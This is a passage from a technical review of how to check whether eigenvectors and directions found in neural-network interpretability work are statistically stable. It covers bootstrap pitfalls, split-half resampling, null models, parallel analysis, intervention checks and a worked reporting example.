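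|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% |

Random directions never removed more than 7 per cent. The modes therefore affect the task, but principal components affect it more. Part of this difference may arise because removing high-variance directions changes the activations more. Removing equal amounts of variance in each case would test whether the principal components are also more relevant to the task. The modes also did not isolate the attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task. Even 96 of the 128 modes captured only 0.26 of the subspace of one group of heads, about twice the chance level.

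The selected modes were not reproducible either, even though the eigenvalues were. When Dhor and Chen refitted A on new samples and chose the 16 modes with the largest estimated effect, the subspaces from different samples had a median agreement of only 0.29. The small eigengap would suggest this instability.

They then tested whether Koopman modes do better over longer distances. They used up to 64 directions at one layer to predict the activations k layers later, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is the best possible and 1 is the score of a random subspace. Principal components predicted better at every distance tested, but their lead over Koopman modes shrank from 0.48 at k = 1 to 0.12 at k = 9. So high variance at one layer is a less reliable guide to what survives as the distance grows, but the experiments do not show that Koopman modes are a better guide.

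Dhor and Chen found another conflict between reproducible spectra and reproducible features. They trained sparse autoencoders with a penalty that favoured consistent behaviour across layers. The penalty reduced the difference between spectra from separate samples by 41 per cent, but over the same range, the average similarity between the closest features from different random seeds fell from 0.526 to 0.428.

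### What interventions add

Interventions can detect the problem in the absolute-value network, which resampling cannot, because they test how changing the activations along a direction affects the output. Removing the first component in that network does not affect the output, whatever the component's eigenvalue, while removing the second makes the output constant.

Any direction that partly overlaps with one the network uses will have some effect on the output, so an effect does not prove that the direction is the right one. In the same network, a step along the first neuron alone changes the output 71 per cent as much as an equally long step along (1, 1). To support a claim about one direction, an analyst has to compare its effect with those of neighbouring directions and of other changes of equal size.

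Finding no effect can also mislead. If the activations contain several copies of the same information, as Naowarat and colleagues found for gender in BERT, removing the direction that holds one copy may barely change the output, even if the network uses that direction when the other copies are missing.

The best direction for reading a feature may also differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose a network represents two features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not perpendicular. Adding the first feature means moving along (1, 0). To read it without interference from the second, an analyst takes the inner product with a vector perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), such as (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from (1, 0). A probe direction can therefore be accurate and stable even though steering along it changes both features.

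Directions still need stability tests even when intervening on them has an effect. In Dhor and Chen's experiment, removing modes had a much larger effect than removing random directions, but a new sample selected a largely different set of modes. Names given to the modes from the first sample would not have carried over to the second, even though the causal effect was real. Researchers could test whether both the effect and the direction are reproducible by estimating the directions on separate samples, then intervening with each estimate on the same new prompts.

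## Which stability checks should an interpretability paper report?

Researchers who interpret eigenvectors have no agreed list of checks to report. Climate scientists, neuroscientists and statisticians worked out most of the necessary checks for their own data. The table below puts them in order for neural networks, since some depend on earlier ones. For example, an analyst can't tell whether to compare vectors or subspaces before grouping the eigenvalues.

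| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish the eigenvalues with error bars | eigenvectors taken from a flat part of the spectrum |
| 2. Group eigenvalues whose error bars overlap | names for arbitrary axes within a cluster |
| 3. Recompute the eigenvectors on resampled documents or other independent units | sampling error, including error hidden by counting tokens |
| 4. Match subspaces before comparing vectors | false alarms from swapped ranks and flipped signs |
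| 5. Report principal angles beside a random baseline | chance agreement, or one lost direction behind a high average |
| 6. Repeat over seeds, checkpoints and preprocessing | directions peculiar to one run or one setting |
| 7. Run the whole analysis on a null model | patterns that the method or the data would produce anyway |
| 8. Intervene on the direction and on random directions in its cluster | directions the network does not use, or effects that belong to the whole cluster |

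### Error bars and groups

For a covariance matrix, North's rule covers the first two steps. The R function *northTest* draws the error bars and counts the components whose bars do not overlap. As explained earlier, bars of two standard errors are safer than the one that North's rule uses. In *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Gille teaches oceanography students to treat two components with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair, and adds that this does not make them meaningless. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes similar proposals to work with groups of components whose eigenvalues are well separated from the rest.

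A paper should list at least one more eigenvalue than it interprets, because the last component's gap depends on the next eigenvalue. It should also state the effective sample size used to compute the error bars. There is no equally simple error-bar formula for the Hessian or the gradient kernel, but an analyst can recompute their eigenvalues on resampled data and use the spread instead. The kernel's eigenvalues grow with the number of inputs, so the analyst should divide them by that number before measuring the spread.

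### Splitting the data in half

The simplest way to resample is to split the data randomly into two halves and repeat the analysis on each. All the tokens of a document should go into the same half. Otherwise, both halves share that document's peculiarities, and their results agree too closely. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) similarly explains that, in neural recordings, multiplying responses from two repeats of an experiment removes noise that is independent between the repeats, but not noise that they share. For a probe, the unit to keep within one half may instead be the speaker, the topic or the wording of the prompt.

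Huang's estimate of the operator norm of the error, introduced earlier, also comes from two halves. To see why it works, let A be the population matrix, and let the halves give A + E₁ and A + E₂. The matrix from all the data is their average, so its error is

E = (E₁ + E₂)/2

The analyst can't compute this without knowing A, but subtracting one half from the other cancels A and leaves

(E₁ − E₂)/2 = half the difference between the two matrices

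Since E₁ and E₂ are independent and average zero, their sum and difference have the same typical size. The operator norm of half their difference therefore estimates ‖E‖, and averaging over several random splits makes the estimate steadier. For a Hessian, this doesn't require storing either matrix, because power iteration on the difference needs only one Hessian-vector product from each half per iteration.

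The split-half estimate of the error norm is slightly too low in high dimensions. With 1,024 samples in 4,096 dimensions and every true variance equal to 1, the noise edge is 9, so the true error has norm 8, while random matrix theory gives about 7 for the estimate. That is accurate enough to show whether an eigengap exceeds 2‖E‖, the threshold below which the bounds discussed earlier don't guarantee anything.

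If the angle between the eigenvectors from the two halves of the data is small, it is about twice the error of the eigenvector from all the data. Each half has half the samples, which doubles the squared error, and the two halves' independent errors add, so the squared angle is about four times the full-sample squared error.

### When the bootstrap misleads

The bootstrap draws as many documents as the original data set contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Recomputing the eigenvectors for hundreds of such samples gives a distribution of eigenvectors at the full sample size. *Bootstrap confidence sets for spectral projectors of sample covariance* (2017) uses a bootstrap to build a confidence set for a subspace, which suits groups of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are nearly equal.

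The bootstrap works best when the variance lies in few directions. *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (Yao and Lopes, 2021) proves that the bootstrap's error for the leading eigenvalues is at most about the effective rank divided by √n, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,024 samples, this ratio is about 0.05 for eigenvalues that fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. For a single signal of variance 5 among 4,096 dimensions of unit-variance noise, it is about 26, so the bound is uninformative. *Improved Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for the Operator Norm* (Lopes, 2022) shows that the bootstrap can also estimate the distribution of ‖E‖ when the eigenvalues fall off as a fast enough power of their index.

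Bootstrapping overstates the stability of eigenvectors with tied eigenvalues. Suppose the data are Gaussian and the two largest population eigenvalues are equal. The top eigenvectors of two independent samples then point in unrelated directions within the plane of the tied eigenvectors, with a mean squared cosine of 0.5. But sampling error separates the two eigenvalues in any one sample, and every bootstrap resample is drawn from data that already have this separation. For large samples, the mean squared cosine between the original top eigenvector and a bootstrapped one is therefore about 0.8, which makes an arbitrary axis look partly reproducible. Comparing two separate halves of the data would give the correct figure of 0.5.

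When the dimension d is comparable to the number of samples n, noise alone creates gaps between eigenvalues, and the bootstrap does not correct for them. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, simulated 1,000 samples with up to 500 dimensions. When all the true eigenvalues were 1, the sample gap between the first two was too large, and the bootstrap underestimated this excess, so subtracting its estimate would still leave a false gap. Bootstrap percentile intervals seldom contained the true top eigenvalue unless it was far above the others.

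The bootstrap can also overstate instability. In the same simulations, with 500 dimensions and no signal, it overstated the variance of the top eigenvalue by up to 60-fold, partly because resampling repeats some vectors. With 1,024 samples in 4,096 dimensions, about 19 vectors appear at least four times in a typical resample. Each adds a variance of at least 16 along its own direction. That is more than the eigenvalue of 10 that the signal of variance 5 produces, so the top eigenvector of the resample mostly reflects repeated vectors.

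El Karoui and Purdom conclude that the bootstrap is trustworthy for a few large, distinct eigenvalues far above the rest. For flatter spectra, *Bootstrapping spectral statistics in high dimensions* (Lopes and Blandino, 2017) instead proposes generating artificial data from a fitted model, but the method applies to eigenvalues rather than directions. A split-half comparison is the safer main result for an interpretability paper, with the bootstrap as a supplement when the eigenvalues fall quickly.

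### Matching, angles and baselines

Comparing eigenvectors by rank and sign can make a reproducible analysis look unstable. In *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses* (2021), principal components of simulated data with a fairly flat spectrum hardly reproduced until the signs were aligned. Even then, only the first two reproduced well, and only in the larger subsamples.

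Some researchers match components one to one. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* (2024) split a data set of human traits in half 1,000 times and paired the components from the two halves with an algorithm designed for matching marriage partners. The first five components had a squared correlation above 0.2 between halves in at least 95 per cent of the splits. A squared correlation of 0.2 is a correlation of only about 0.45, so passing this threshold is weak support for naming a component. One-to-one matching also fails when a cluster of components with similar eigenvalues has rotated, because each old component is then a mixture of several new ones. An analyst should first compare such clusters as subspaces and match single vectors only where the eigenvalues are separate.

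*Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) reports principal angles and the angle expected from random directions. Of the 11 subspaces that appeared in both the original and repeat brain scans, nine had most of their angles below this random bound. In thousands of dimensions the bound is close to 90 degrees, so even a large angle can fall below it. A paper should therefore also report the largest angle and the overlap with a subspace for an unrelated concept.

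The sixth step is to repeat these comparisons across settings. Changes in preprocessing, such as centring, dropping the longest vectors or choosing a neighbouring layer, are the easiest to test. To compare networks trained from different seeds, the analyst needs to use the same inputs for each. When comparing checkpoints, the analyst should also report how far the parameters moved between them.

### Null models and parallel analysis

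*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 paper runs 300 film-review sentences through a BERT network with random weights and correlates the principal components of each layer with the sentiment of the sentences. Some correlations pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, although the network has learned nothing. Correcting for multiple tests should remove most of these. It would not remove effects in a trained network that are well above chance but no larger than those in a random network, so a comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

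The null model has to match the claim. Comparing results with an untrained network tests whether training produced a pattern. Comparing them with a random walk tests whether a curve in a plot of training needs any explanation beyond accumulated random steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random. That can test a claim about single neurons but not one about principal components, because the rotation leaves every input's scores on the components unchanged.

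Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, tests how many components are larger than noise alone would produce. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes a version that starts with a data matrix with one row per sample and one column per feature. The analyst shuffles each column separately, so every feature keeps its variance but loses its correlation with the others. After 19 such shuffles, the analyst keeps the first component if its singular value exceeds the largest first singular value from the shuffled data, then tests the second component, and so on until one fails. If there were no signal, the real value would be the largest of the 20 about one time in 20, which makes this a 5 per cent test.

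*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) cites evidence that parallel analysis is among the most accurate classical methods. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proved that it finds large components under certain conditions but misses smaller ones. The method shuffles the data, which turns the variance of a large component into extra noise that hides smaller components. This problem is called shadowing.

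Massive activations would cause severe shadowing. In the earlier example, they gave the first component a variance of 24.75, while no other exceeded about 1. If two coordinates share this variance equally, shuffling them separately leaves each with about 12.4. The first component still passes, but the second would also have to exceed about 12.4, so the analysis reports only one component even if the data contain more. Removing the tokens with massive activations first avoids this. Some newer versions subtract each component before testing the next, but *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that existing versions remain sensitive to large signals.

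When the data are tokens, shuffling also breaks the dependence between tokens from the same document. This makes the noise level too low, so too many components pass. Using one vector per document avoids this problem. As with a scree plot, even a correct count of components doesn't show that their directions are separate.

### Cross-validated PCA

Neuroscientists who show an animal the same image twice get two different responses, because brain activity varies from trial to trial. Stringer and colleagues developed cross-validated PCA to measure only the variance that the images cause. *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) gives the method in formulas. The analyst computes an eigenvector u from the first set of responses, projects both sets onto it, and averages the product over the images:

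signal variance along u ≈ average of (u·x₁)(u·x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the centred responses to one image. If u only fits noise in the first set, the product averages zero.

Stringer and colleagues used cross-validation to analyse the activity of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, and concluded that the variance of the nth component falls off as 1/n. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that these estimates are biased. Cross-validation removes noise from the measured variance, but it does not correct the eigenvectors, which noise tilts away from the directions of greatest signal variance. The method therefore measures the signal along the wrong axes. Using an estimator that does not rely on eigenvectors, Pospisil and Pillow found that the variance of the later components falls off about 20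 per cent faster than Stringer and colleagues had estimated.

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, added held-out images to the procedure. They learned directions from one set of images, measured shared variance on another, repeated this over eight divisions of the data, and compared the results with 5,000 shuffles of the image labels. They also averaged neighbouring components in bins. This let them detect variance in components far beyond those they could detect individually, but the binned averages give no information about any single direction.

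A network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same input, so it has no repeated trials in this sense. An analyst could instead use two paraphrases of each text and measure the variance they share. A simpler check is to compute the eigenvectors on some documents and measure the variance along them on others. In the example with a signal of variance 5 and 1,024 samples in 4,096 dimensions, the top sample eigenvalue is 10, but the variance of new data along that eigenvector is only 2.5. From this drop, the analyst could tell that the direction is mostly wrong, even though the eigengap looks convincing.

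### Interventions within a cluster

The last check tests whether an effect is specific to a named direction or shared by its whole cluster. For a small step within a plane, the change in the output is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the most effective direction in the plane. A random direction in the plane therefore has, on average, half the squared effect of the best one. If an eigenvector's effect falls within the range of effects from random steps of the same length in its cluster, the paper should attribute the effect to the cluster.

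Even a clearly larger effect may be due to chance, because noise can turn an arbitrary axis towards the direction that produces the effect. Intervening with estimates from separate samples, as described earlier, would reveal this. If the analyst chose an axis for its effect, they should also test it on prompts they didn't use to choose it.

### Calls for standards, and the case for a threshold

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, how well the explanation fits, how uncertain it is, and which null models it beats. If several explanations fit equally well, authors should report all of them, not just one. For eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues, that means reporting the subspace they span. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

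Much of the supporting evidence comes from circuit discovery, which looks for the connections in a network that carry out a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran a standard method on 100 bootstrap samples for each of several tasks and models. The Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.561. They suggest an index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a provisional minimum for calling a circuit stable, and say that a principled threshold needs wider discussion.

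Better methods only partly remove the need for such standards, because they can reduce sampling error but can't make two prompt templates use the same circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents an improved method whose circuits agreed across samples of 1,000 prompts at least as well as before, and often better. But circuits for different templates still differed, and in one GPT-2 experiment two groups of templates had almost no connections in common. In Méloux and colleagues' averages, by contrast, paraphrasing changed circuits less than bootstrapping did. Averaging over many templates may have hidden the differences that Wu and colleagues found by separating them.

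*A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) proposes a single stability index for several matrices, including the Hessian and the gradient kernel. The index can bound how sensitive a network is to small changes. But it uses only the largest eigenvalue or singular value of each matrix, so it contains no information about eigengaps and can't replace the checks described here.

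No field has settled on a threshold for the angle or overlap at which an analyst may name a direction. The best argument for a common threshold is that authors who set their own can pick one that their results pass. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested whether its measure of representations changed with the random seed used to compute it, and all 30 differences were below its limit of 0.05. Five would have failed at a limit of 0.01. A common threshold would also let readers compare papers and give reviewers a reason to ask for the measurement.

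But the same score can mean different things in different analyses. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers the Jaccard index to 0.71, below the proposed minimum, but replacing one in a circuit of 100 lowers it only to 0.98. Subspace overlap depends on dimension in the same way. The purpose matters too, because a direction that lets a probe detect a property accurately may be useless for steering. A fixed threshold would also encourage authors to try different settings until one passed. These problems seem enough to rule out a universal threshold for now. Authors can still set a threshold in advance for their own purpose, and they should publish the angles whether or not the result passes.

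### Which checks for which matrix, and at what cost

| Matrix | What to resample | Most informative checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | training examples, at one checkpoint | numerical error of the eigenvectors; split halves; later checkpoints | Hessian-vector products |
| Gradient kernel | inputs | agreement on a third set of inputs; untrained network | gradients for every input |
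| Activation covariance | documents and prompt sets | removing the longest vectors; parallel analysis; held-out variance | one pass through the data |
| Second moment or other matrix behind a probe | documents, speakers or prompt wordings | shuffled labels, if the method uses labels; subspaces for other concepts; interventions | labelled data |

Most of these checks are practical for large models. For activations, the analyst can divide the documents into 20 blocks and store the number of activation vectors h in each block, their sum, and the sum of hhᵀ. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this takes about 67 megabytes per block in single precision. The analyst can then compute the covariance matrix for any half of the blocks, or any bootstrap sample of them, from weighted sums of the stored values, without running the model again. For a Hessian, analyzing two halves of the data separately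 takes about as much compute as analyzing all of it once.

Null models can also take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several need at most one forward pass, and that the smallest possible p-value with B null runs is 1/(B + 1), so 20 runs can give a p-value below 0.05. Retraining a large model with new seeds is usually infeasible, but authors can test smaller models that are available with several seeds, or limit their claims to the one network they studied.

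A reasonable minimum is the first five steps, one change of preprocessing, and one null model. A claim that the network uses a direction also needs the intervention, and a claim about training or about networks in general needs a comparison across checkpoints or seeds.

### A worked example

Suppose the five largest eigenvalues of an activation covariance are 10, 4.1, 4.0, 1.2 and 0.3, with 2,000 effective samples in 1,000 dimensions, and the later components add little variance. North's formula gives standard errors of about 0.32, 0.13, 0.13, 0.04 and 0.01. Only the error bars around 4.1 and 4.0 overlap.

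The earlier formula for typical angles shows that mixing with the second eigenvector rotates the first by about 1.4 degrees. Including the other three raises this to 2.0 degrees. The fourth eigenvector is off by about 1.7 degrees, so components 1 and 4 can be named individually. For components 2 and 3, the formula gives a mixing angle of 52 degrees, which is far outside its valid range, so their individual axes are close to arbitrary. However, the plane they span has an expected overlap of 0.999 with the true plane. Component 5 might also be stable, but that depends on the sixth eigenvalue, which the analyst has not published.

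If the 2,000 effective samples came from 200,000 tokens, treating every token as independent would hide the problem. The error bars would be ten times shorter, so those around 4.1 and 4.0 would no longer overlap, and the formula would give an angle of only 5 degrees.

The worst-case bounds, by contrast, are too cautious. A split-half estimate of ‖E‖ would be about 0.4, mostly from error along the first component. With that estimate, Yu and colleagues' bound limits the error in the first eigenvector to about 8 degrees but allows up to 63 degrees in the fourth. That is too loose to justify naming component 4, so the evidence for naming it has to come from resampling.

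The table below shows how a paper could report these results. Its angles are theoretical predictions. A real paper would report measured angles and add rows for preprocessing, seeds, the null model and interventions.

| | Component 1 | Components 2 and 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue ± standard error | 10.0 ± 0.32 | 4.1 ± 0.13 and 4.0 ± 0.13 | 1.2 ± 0.04 |
| Interpreted as | direction | plane only | direction |
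| Typical angle from the truth | 2.0° | 1.7° | 1.7° |
| Typical angle between halves | 4.0° | 3.5° | 3.4° |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
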